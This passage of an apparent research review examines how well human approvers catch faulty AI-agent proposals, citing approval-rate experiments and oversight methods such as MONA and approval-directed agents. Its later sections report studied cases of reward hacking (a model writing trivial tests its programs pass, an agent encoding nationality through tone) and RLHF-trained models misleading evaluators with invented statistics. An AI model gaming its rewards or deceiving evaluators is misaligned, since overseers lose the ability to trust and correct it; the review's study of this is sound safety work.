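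The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

He et al. call a review substantive if it includes a comment written by a person, and a silent approval if it doesn't. The share of pull requests with a substantive review also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. This is consistent with each reviewer having a fixed amount of careful attention and meeting the extra demand with quick approvals. It doesn't prove that explanation, because a reviewer can read a change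 closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without a comment.

Some of the results suggest that reviewers engaged with the AI-written changes they looked at. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. But there were too many changes for reviewers to look at them all.

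The company didn't see an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after merging AI-written code. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, or the human reviews that disappeared hadn't been catching much. The faults may also not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop, because these measures miss many defects and incidents. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. The study counts reviews but doesn't measure which faults reviewers caught or missed. Researchers have examined that separately in an experiment with 1,053 testers.

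### When oversight wears down the approver

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so the value of an hour of review depends on how the approver spent the hours and years before it. They dispute the budget calculation's assumption that an hour of review is a fixed quantity, which an organisation can use well or badly.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation" in a 1983 paper. As an automated system takes over more of a task, its human operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The operator is then least prepared to step in when something unusual happens, which is when human help is most needed. Mitchell and colleagues build on her paper to argue that the same applies to people who oversee AI agents. Approvers get fewer occasions to look for evidence or work through a problem themselves, and those who use agents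 while learning a task may never acquire the skills to judge whether it was done well.

This account combines two effects that work over different lengths of time. Fatigue sets in during a session of repeated prompts and leads to inattention. Loss of skill takes much longer and changes why an approver misses a fault. A developer who knew the billing system by heart might have noticed the missing invoices on a first reading. After two years of leaving that system to agents, they might need an hour to find the same fault, and later they might not know what to investigate. The review budget would have to grow to maintain the same protection.

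Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat an approval as evidence that an agent did well and use it in training, tired approvers will reward plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. Later agents will produce more of these plans, which makes careful review even less likely.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan that is already running. This difference is a good reason to expect approval to be harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of automation, from users' own reports or from early studies, such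 as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The case for fatigue is fairly intuitive, but it is not yet known whether years of approving agents' proposals erode the skill to judge them.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Inattentive approvers need the kind of support that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. An organisation can cut the number of requests by letting agents act freely within set limits, or by grouping related changes into one review. It can also schedule breaks and ask approvers to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. These measures take up review time. If the approver with two hours takes 20 minutes of breaks, they can fit in 8 careful reviews instead of 10, so each review has to catch 25% more to make up for the two lost. That much improvement seems possible for someone who was approving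 prompts half asleep, but unlikely for someone who was already alert.

An approver may need an hour to check a script but have only two minutes. Breaks won't help if the approver is already well rested. They need faster ways to investigate and a better way to choose what to investigate. A model might rank the proposals, point to a suspicious line or split a long script into parts that several people can check. Sometimes a better display is enough, such as one that shows what the script archives next to what it deletes. The organisation can also pay for more approvers or accept fewer proposals for review.

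Lack of understanding is the hardest of the three to remedy, because reading the proposal more carefully or for longer won't give the approver the knowledge they need. That knowledge has to come from elsewhere, most likely a model, and the approver then needs some reason to trust the model's output. Until they have one, it is safer to depend less on their verdict. An organisation can deny agents access to systems where a mistake would be irreversible, or require a full backup before any deletion, though a backup wouldn't help if the script had sent the invoices to a stranger.

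## What human approvers catch in practice

Measuring how many bad proposals an approver misses requires knowing which proposals are bad. Records of real use rarely contain that information, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers knew where the faults were.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and approved Claude Code's requests as they went. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour.

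Testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%) and missed the other 86.4%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic approver, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only 6 of the commands that testers refused got past auto mode, so adding the testers' refusals would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and the ones who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Still, one would expect a drop of this size if people stop reading after a while.

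The result points to inattention. If the commands were as plainly dangerous as Anthropic describes, a tester could have seen the problem just by reading the command carefully. Lack of understanding also seems unlikely to explain the drop, since people don't forget what a delete command does during a session.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so their false alarm rate is unknown. Claude Code users in general refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate late in a session, their miss rate and false alarm rate would add up to 98%, barely better than the 100% expected from random clicking. This estimate is rough because the 3% comes from other people doing other work.

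It's hard to say how well the result carries over to real projects. Testers in a throwaway environment have little to lose, so they may have read the command and approved it anyway, and the experiment can't separate such indifference from inattention. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them would normally be more careful. Anthropic sells the product that did well, and it published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Its account doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

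The programmer Simon Willison commented on the experiment on his blog the next day. He accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, and he points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads). Nobody appears to have replicated the tester experiment.

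### When bad proposals are common

Approvers did much better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent that handled everyday matters such as email, purchases and personal data. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

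One group approved or refused each action. A model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. The 35 people in this group, with four rules each, faced 245 overreach actions. Of these, 148 went ahead, a miss rate of about 60%, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 when asked.

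Yan reports that the group who decided on every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than the group with rules (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They still missed around 40% of it. They also blocked roughly 6 points more than the model did, but a gap that small could easily be chance in a study of this size.

These approvers probably missed 40% rather than 86% partly because bad proposals were common. More than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could run to dozens of prompts. Someone who has just caught an agent making an unwanted purchase has a reason to read the next request. Yan's participants also saw only 18 actions and had judged two examples of each consequence beforehand, which may have alerted them to what could go wrong. Bad proposals are probably rare in most real work, so Anthropic's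 set-up is more realistic in this respect.

The remaining misses look mostly like inattention, since participants could compare each action with what they had asked the agent to do. Some may not have been misses, because Yan counts any action outside the original request as overreach, and a participant might have understood an extra action and been happy with it.

### Approval in everyday use

Outside experiments, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company thinks this suggests that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. An overall approval rate like this is weak evidence by itself.

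Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of commands. The difference suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they judge plans better. Someone might reject a sound plan because they would rather use a different library, or because reading it made them think of something else they wanted. A person who rejected 39% of plans at random would still accept 61% of the bad ones.

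Many requests also never reach a person. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic considers many of these rules, such as one that permits everything beginning with `python`, equivalent in practice to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. The people who still see prompts, and approve 97% of them, may therefore be more cautious than users as a whole.

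*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and identifies failures of user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, often called "YOLO mode", because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

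Most of the 31 uninformative prompts are cases of lack of time. The command `python3 setup.py` didn't show what damage it would do, but the user could have opened the script and read it. In the other 80 reports, an approver's inattention can't explain the damage, because nobody was reviewing individual actions. The users had decided that reviewing wasn't worth the effort. We can't calculate a miss rate from reports of damage, since they leave out all the approvals that went well and all the bad ones that nobody reported.

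A survey suggests that the same developers are careful about one kind of proposal and careless about another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. They may be most careful where they expect to find faults. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review wouldn't reveal it.

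Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and grow more relaxed about approval prompts, but the survey can't confirm that.

Developers reported these habits themselves, and the 61% includes anyone who reported the habit for "at least one type" of request. A developer who approves requests to read files without checking them but studies every delete command would count. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones, and they don't present the sample as representative. The survey supports the explanation that people skip the reading, but it can't show how many bad actions were approved as a result.

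### Plans that look right

If people pay more attention to plans, they might also judge them better. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 participants and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old. The agent worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation. Its initial plans were flawed for three of the tasks (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

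The experiment's four conditions varied whether participants could edit the plan, and whether they approved or corrected each of the agent's actions or let the agent carry out the plan by itself. For each task, participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed ones almost exactly as often as correct ones. Depending on the task and condition, 79% to 97% trusted a flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted a correct one. If we treat trust as approval, the average miss rate was about 87% and the average false alarm rate about 13%, which is what people would get by accepting 87% of plans at random. The comparison is imperfect because participants could say whether they trusted a plan but couldn't reject it.

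Letting participants edit plans didn't make them better at telling which plans to trust, although 104 of the 121 who could edit changed at least one. Average plan quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell slightly, from 3.8 without editing to 3.6 or 3.7 with it, mainly because people damaged plans that had been correct. For example, when they edited the alarm plan and the agent then ran by itself, the share of correct outcomes fell from 95% to 75%.

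Participants did improve the currency plan. The plan put the user's two transactions into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it would skip the second transaction. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, and the tutorial had explained the one-action limit. The share of participants who got a correct outcome rose from zero without editing to 10% to 13% with editing. The rest still ended up with a missing transaction or another error.

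Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants approved each action, 22% to 23% of the trips were correct, compared with 3% to 6% when the agent ran alone. Most participants still approved a wrong trip, even though they could see both the request and the chosen itinerary. Across all six tasks, the agent reached a correct outcome 54% of the time alone and 56% of the time when participants could edit the plan and approve every action.

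Missing the fault in the wrong itinerary counts as inattention, because participants could have found it by comparing the itinerary with the request. The same is roughly true of the currency plan for those who remembered the tutorial. The other two flawed plans are harder to classify, because spotting their faults could involve checking a step against the list of actions available to the agent, which participants could open with extra effort.

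He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that participants trusted the flawed plans because they were plausible. The plans had a clear numbered structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant reported that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". This differs from clicking through a prompt unread, because a person can read a whole plan and be reassured by its structure without comparing each step with the task.

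The participants had less at stake than real users do. The currency task involved no real money, and a high-quality plan or a correct result earned a bonus of £0.05. Today's models also write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so approvers should see fewer flawed ones. The remaining flaws may be subtler, though, so they may not be easier to notice.

### What developers check instead

Professional developers know more and have more at stake than the participants in these experiments, but they also have more to review. Some of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 relied on the plan or on passing tests instead of reading all the code. One suggested that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the source code as a black box.

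Another shortcut was to skim. One developer looked over the names and inputs of the functions before submitting any code, and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. They also read the agent's summary of its changes to see whether it had done what it said. Skimming can catch an unnecessary function, but it's unlikely to catch an ordinary-looking one that does the wrong thing. Few of the developers watched an agent while it worked, so they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

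Developers also tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One said they would usually "have to trust the model" on unfamiliar libraries. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is useful when the agents make different mistakes, but both agents can have the same misunderstanding. For instance, two agents writing the account-deletion script might both judge inactivity by the date of last login.

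The developers took most of these shortcuts because they lacked time. They knew how to review code and generally believed in doing it, but reviewing everything fully would have cancelled out much of the benefit of using an agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Even trusting the agent in an unfamiliar language, which looks more like a lack of understanding, usually also comes from a lack of time, because the developer could learn the library or ask someone who knows it.

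The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to check, so the shortcuts might work less well on longer ones. The interviews also can't show how many faults got through, which depends on how closely what developers check matches what they care about. The experiment with everyday tasks gives some reason to doubt that reading a plan is a good substitute for checking the work. The evidence about tests is more direct.

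### Maintainers with time to read

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, asked four active maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches that had already passed automated tests. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real issues in these and other open-source projects. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged in the past, without being told which patches came from people.

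The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches, but only about a third to a half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests. METR adjusts for the maintainers' strictness by dividing the acceptance rate for AI-written patches by the rate for human-written ones, so a raw rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. From the adjusted rates, METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the tests.

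A developer who takes passing tests as proof of correctness would have accepted all of these patches. Reviewers rejected some only for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which would not have harmed users. Others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the issue.

Reading the changes was therefore enough for the maintainers to notice faults that the tests had missed. This suggests that approvers who miss such faults usually do so because they are inattentive or short of time, rather than because the faults are too hard for people to understand. But the conditions were unusually good. The maintainers knew their projects, were paid by the hour, and earned a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human-written versions. An approver who has two minutes to review a 400-line script works under very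 different conditions.

The study doesn't give a miss rate either, because METR counted what the maintainers rejected, but nobody checked how many faults remained in the patches they accepted. The study does allow a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. The projects had already merged all 47 human-written patches, so if we assume those were good, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them.

That is probably too harsh. Standards may have changed since the original merges, and the maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use. On average, they considered the human-written patches 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of these disagreements were about finishing touches. Even so, careful review creates extra work, because some of what reviewers send back was already acceptable.

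METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt at each issue, while human contributors normally revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and maintainers may accept patches from later models more often.

Merge records from ordinary projects cover far more code than this, but they are harder to interpret. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study in which organisations that used the coding agent of Cursor, an AI code editor, merged 26% more pull requests than organisations that didn't. Anthropic similarly reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Both figures measure how much work gets through review rather than how well anyone reviewed it.

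The same problem would affect a count of the agent-written pull requests that people merge unchanged. The count would rise if agents wrote better code or if reviewers checked it less carefully.

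## Approving an action compared with supervising training

Researchers designed most scalable oversight methods to produce training signals. A person or a model judges an output, and the judgement becomes a label or a reward that slightly changes the model being trained. By contrast, a person who approves or rejects an agent's proposal decides whether one action happens.

Approving an action is in some ways harder than supervising training, because a single mistake can be irreversible, the agent has to wait for the verdict, and the approver has to predict effects that haven't happened yet. But the comparison with scalable oversight is weaker where the approver's own preference settles the question, because there is then no hidden right answer to find. When a developer uses approvals as training data, approving actions also becomes a way of supervising training, and the approver's blind spots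 influence what the agent proposes next.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Training can tolerate scattered mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 scripts as safe or unsafe and get 50 wrong at random. The 950 correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, so a model can still learn roughly what makes a script unsafe. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. If the labellers always overlook missing invoices, the model learns that missing invoices are fine.

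Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much by itself. Only the system's average behavior matters, over periods much longer than its developers need to gather new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause if the system decides well from then on, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Suppose a decision can cost at most £10 and retraining takes effect after 10 decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is £10,000 for 10,000 decisions, or £1 each, and £100,000 for a million decisions, or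 10p each. If one decision could cost £1 million, the limit for 10,000 decisions would be £1 billion, which is too high to offer any protection. Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind only for learning problems simpler than training neural networks, but Christiano argues informally that something similar should hold for neural networks too.

Suppose agents submit 10,000 proposals, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and the approver catches 90% of the harmful ones. On average, the approver stops 9 of the 10 harmful proposals and one takes effect. One wrong label among 10,000 would hardly matter in training, but the harm from one wrong approval depends on whether anyone can undo the action. If the account-deletion script removes the wrong records and the company has a full backup, someone can restore them in an afternoon. Without a backup, the invoices are permanently lost, even though the approver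 stopped the other 9 harmful proposals.

If each of ten harmful proposals has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To reduce that to 1%, the approver would have to catch 99.9% of harmful proposals. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 14%.

An organisation can move some proposals from the high-stakes group to the low-stakes one by keeping backups or releasing changes to a few customers at a time. This works only if someone notices the harm in time. A customer might not ask for an old invoice until a year after an agent deleted it, when the company has already overwritten its backups.

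Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. The situation could still deteriorate through a thousand small changes that nobody understands. An approver who grants an agent slightly broader access every week faces a smaller version of this risk.

A wrong approval normally affects one action, while a bad habit that a model learns in training can affect everything it does. This advantage of approval disappears if the approval creates a standing rule or becomes training data.

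### The agent is waiting

Someone who labels training data can usually spend longer on a hard case without holding up other work. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the people who supply rewards in training could use prediction markets or entire research projects to judge an action. An approver doesn't have time for a research project while an agent waits to run a command.

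*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* points out that late labels also make online training less effective, since the system is meant to keep learning from its recent behaviour. Training can continue despite late labels, however, whereas a late approval stops the agent's work. If a task needs 20 approvals in sequence and each takes 15 minutes to arrive, the agent spends five hours waiting, however fast it works. By contrast, 20 people could label 20 finished pieces of work in 15 minutes by taking one each.

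A method that takes half an hour to produce a better verdict could therefore be excellent for training but useless for permission prompts. It might still suit the review of a plan or a pull request, because people expect to wait longer for those.

### Judging a forecast

In many scalable oversight experiments, the judge sees a finished answer that is already right or wrong, whereas an approver must judge what will happen if a command runs. The approver can read the command correctly and still misjudge the result, because it also depends on factors such as the contents of the database. For example, if the command deletes inactive accounts, a customer might log in again between the approval and the deletion. A pull request contains finished code, but the approver still has to predict its effects on live systems.

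Running the script on a copy of the database lets the approver observe some of the script's effects instead of predicting them, but only those that the copy reproduces. If the live system emails customers when their accounts are deleted and the copy doesn't, the trial run won't reveal that the script will trigger those emails.

This difference makes approval harder, but judging results is also risky, because an agent that has already acted may have tampered with the evidence, like the system that left a camera showing a diamond that was no longer there. An approver who decides before the agent acts can't be fooled by results faked by the proposed action, although earlier actions may have misled them.

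### When the approver sets the standard

Whether two years is the right cutoff for an inactive account may depend on who is deciding, unlike whether a program passes a test. If the employee who approves the script also sets that policy, there is no correct cutoff until they choose one. A model could calculate how many accounts each cutoff would delete, but it couldn't determine the correct cutoff for them.

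Researchers usually test scalable oversight on tasks with known answers so that they can count the judge's mistakes. We can learn little from these experiments about judgments that have no independently correct answer. This weakens the comparison, because part of an approver's job is to say what they want, and that doesn't necessarily get harder as agents become more capable.

An approver can still be wrong when a task has no clear criteria. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear evaluation criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about it. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that people's judgement is systematically flawed on many fuzzy research tasks, such as deciding what a result implies.

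Even when the approver sets the goal, they can be wrong about whether a proposal achieves it, as with the script that also removes paying customers. Other people may also have a say in the goal. If the law requires the company to keep its invoices, the employee can't waive that requirement by clicking "yes".

### Agents that choose what people would approve

Approval can also guide how an agent chooses its actions. In 2014, Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. For each available action, such an agent estimates how highly a person would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to lead to the best result. In chess, an approval-directed agent plays the move it expects the person to rate highest, rather than the move it expects is most likely to win.

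The approval-directed agent may play worse chess, because it doesn't make a brilliant move that the person would mistake for a blunder. But it also has no reason to pursue a plan whose merits the person can't see. Christiano also expected that if the person rated actions carelessly, the agent would become careless too, but wouldn't aggressively pursue the wrong goal.

Unlike an agent that must propose each action for approval, an approval-directed agent can act without asking. It predicts how a person would rate an action after long consideration, rather than what they would click in a hurry. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a design in which the system takes 99% of its actions without any check. In the remaining 1%, a second learner can challenge the proposed action, and a human operator scores it only if it is challenged. The learners choose as if a score will follow,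 so a few careful judgements can influence many actions. This is a good use of human time when stakes are low, but no one can stop a catastrophic action among the 99% that go unchecked.

Simple approvals also leave out how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes the person knows whether the bridge will hold. If the person always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the person instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but this is now lower than the detour's rating, so the agent takes the detour.

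A log of approvals usually contains only "yes" and "no". If a developer trains an agent on that log, the agent can learn which proposals people reject, but not that one rejected proposal would have wasted a minute and another would have destroyed the billing records.

### MONA: rewards based on foresight

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

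In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action to increase the reward for that action plus the rewards for everything that follows. The agent can therefore learn to do something in step 1 that pays off in step 10, even if nobody understands the connection. With MONA, training adjusts each action to increase only its own reward. That alone would often make the agent short-sighted, so an overseer, who may be a person or a model, adds a reward for how useful they expect the action to be later:

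reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer has to base this approval on their own foresight, without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of the first model's own tests it passed.

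Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 point for correctness. The program then earns 1 point if the tests are easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the total, which is 2 points for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits that step with 1 point either way, so the agent gains nothing by making its tests easier.

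With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as a set of tests that all had the same expected output. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on separate, high-quality ones. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on the separate tests. Both versions received the same feedback at each step, and the researchers trained each version ten times.

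The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how common the problem is. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

Another experiment shows why the overseer shouldn't wait for results. An agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and each loan decision then depended on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that using nationality led to more "correct" decisions. In one version, they based approval on the decisions a fixed model made after reading the rewritten text. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of that text, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

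A company that wants to train agents on approvals should therefore record the approver's verdict before the action runs, and be wary of changing it because the result looked good. The drawback is that the training data will then include the approver's wrong forecasts.

MONA also doesn't help if a single action can fool the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent no longer has an incentive to influence future rewards, but it can still have an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a person think the action will turn out well. They advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. By that standard, a 400-line script is too large a step for an approver with two minutes. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they consider today's risks limited and because it may prevent agents from learning strategies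 that are good but hard to understand.

### Learning to persuade the evaluator

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what can happen when a single answer can fool an evaluator. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model with rewards that imitate people's ratings. The study compared how well people judged answers from two small models, now several generations old, before and after the models had this training.

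In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

After training, people approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. The miss rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, rose in all three set-ups:

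| Task and source of reward | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Inattention doesn't explain the increase. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions whether the answers came from before or after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540). On the questions, the trained models were better at making wrong answers sound convincing, for example by inventing statistics. Wrong programs written after training were harder to read, and some passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests, while those written before training typically failed the first.

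Later work casts doubt on how natural this effect was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model, which stood in for the human evaluator, didn't see the passage. The model therefore had little chance of answering correctly, and the reward model could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

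Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the set-up with general chat preferences, this time giving a newer model the full passages and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. The pattern also disappeared when they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passages again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore can't be the only explanation for the original result.

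The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. The original researchers defend the design in a reply published there, arguing that cutting long texts is common and that a reward model without the passage represents people who don't have time to check it.

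That defence is reasonable for approvers who see only a short prompt. It is less convincing for agents, which can often read the files they need and so are more likely to earn approval by being right. The experiment shows that a model can learn to persuade evaluators instead of improving its answers, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that misleading behaviour has occurred in real products trained on user feedback, and an approver is closer to a user than to a hired evaluator.

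### Errors concentrate where approvers don't look

Training an agent on human approvals can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, even if the agent never tries to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this training concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

Suppose an agent submits 100 bad proposals, of which 90 have obvious faults and 10 have subtle ones. The approver catches 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, so 9 of each get through and the approver misses 18% of the bad proposals. Now suppose a developer trains the agent on these verdicts, and training reduces each kind of fault by the percentage the approver caught. Over the same amount of work, the agent now submits 9 proposals with obvious faults and 9 with subtle ones. The approver misses about 1 of the obvious faults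 and 8 of the subtle ones, which is 50% of the bad proposals.

Training still helped in this example, because the number of bad proposals that took effect fell from 18 to 9, so a higher miss rate doesn't by itself mean more harm gets through. But the approver now gives much less protection against the faults that remain, and may not realise it, since most proposals look better than before. Testing the approver with planted obvious errors would also be misleading, because the approver would still catch 90% of them.

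Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make different kinds of mistakes from people, so a reviewer's experience with human colleagues may be a poor guide. In their example, a research agent tests whether a model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals, and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher is unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

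The argument is about AI systems that do alignment research, and Bowkis and colleagues don't test it experimentally. They acknowledge that many of current models' errors are still fairly easy to catch, and that in most fields, later experience exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. If approvers keep accepting code that makes a website slow, users will complain and the developer can correct the training data. The developer can also correct the data after approvers accept a script that permanently deletes invoices, but that won't recover the invoices.

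## Decomposition: reviewing a proposal in parts

An approver who can't check a whole script in the time available may still be able to answer one question about it, such as which kinds of record it deletes. Decomposition splits a hard evaluation into smaller questions like that one, and someone then combines the answers into a verdict. Researchers described two versions of the idea in 2018, both as ways to train models.

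### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted to train models on tasks that no single person can do or judge, such as designing a public transit system. In their method, iterated amplification, a person works with several copies of the model that they are training:

1. The person receives a hard question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
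2. A copy of the model answers the smaller question.
3. After a fixed number of smaller questions, the person uses the answers to decide on an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains on the original question and the final answer, so it learns to give that answer directly.

At first the model's answers are useless, and the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the model learns next. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person breaks a question into smaller ones and combines the answers.

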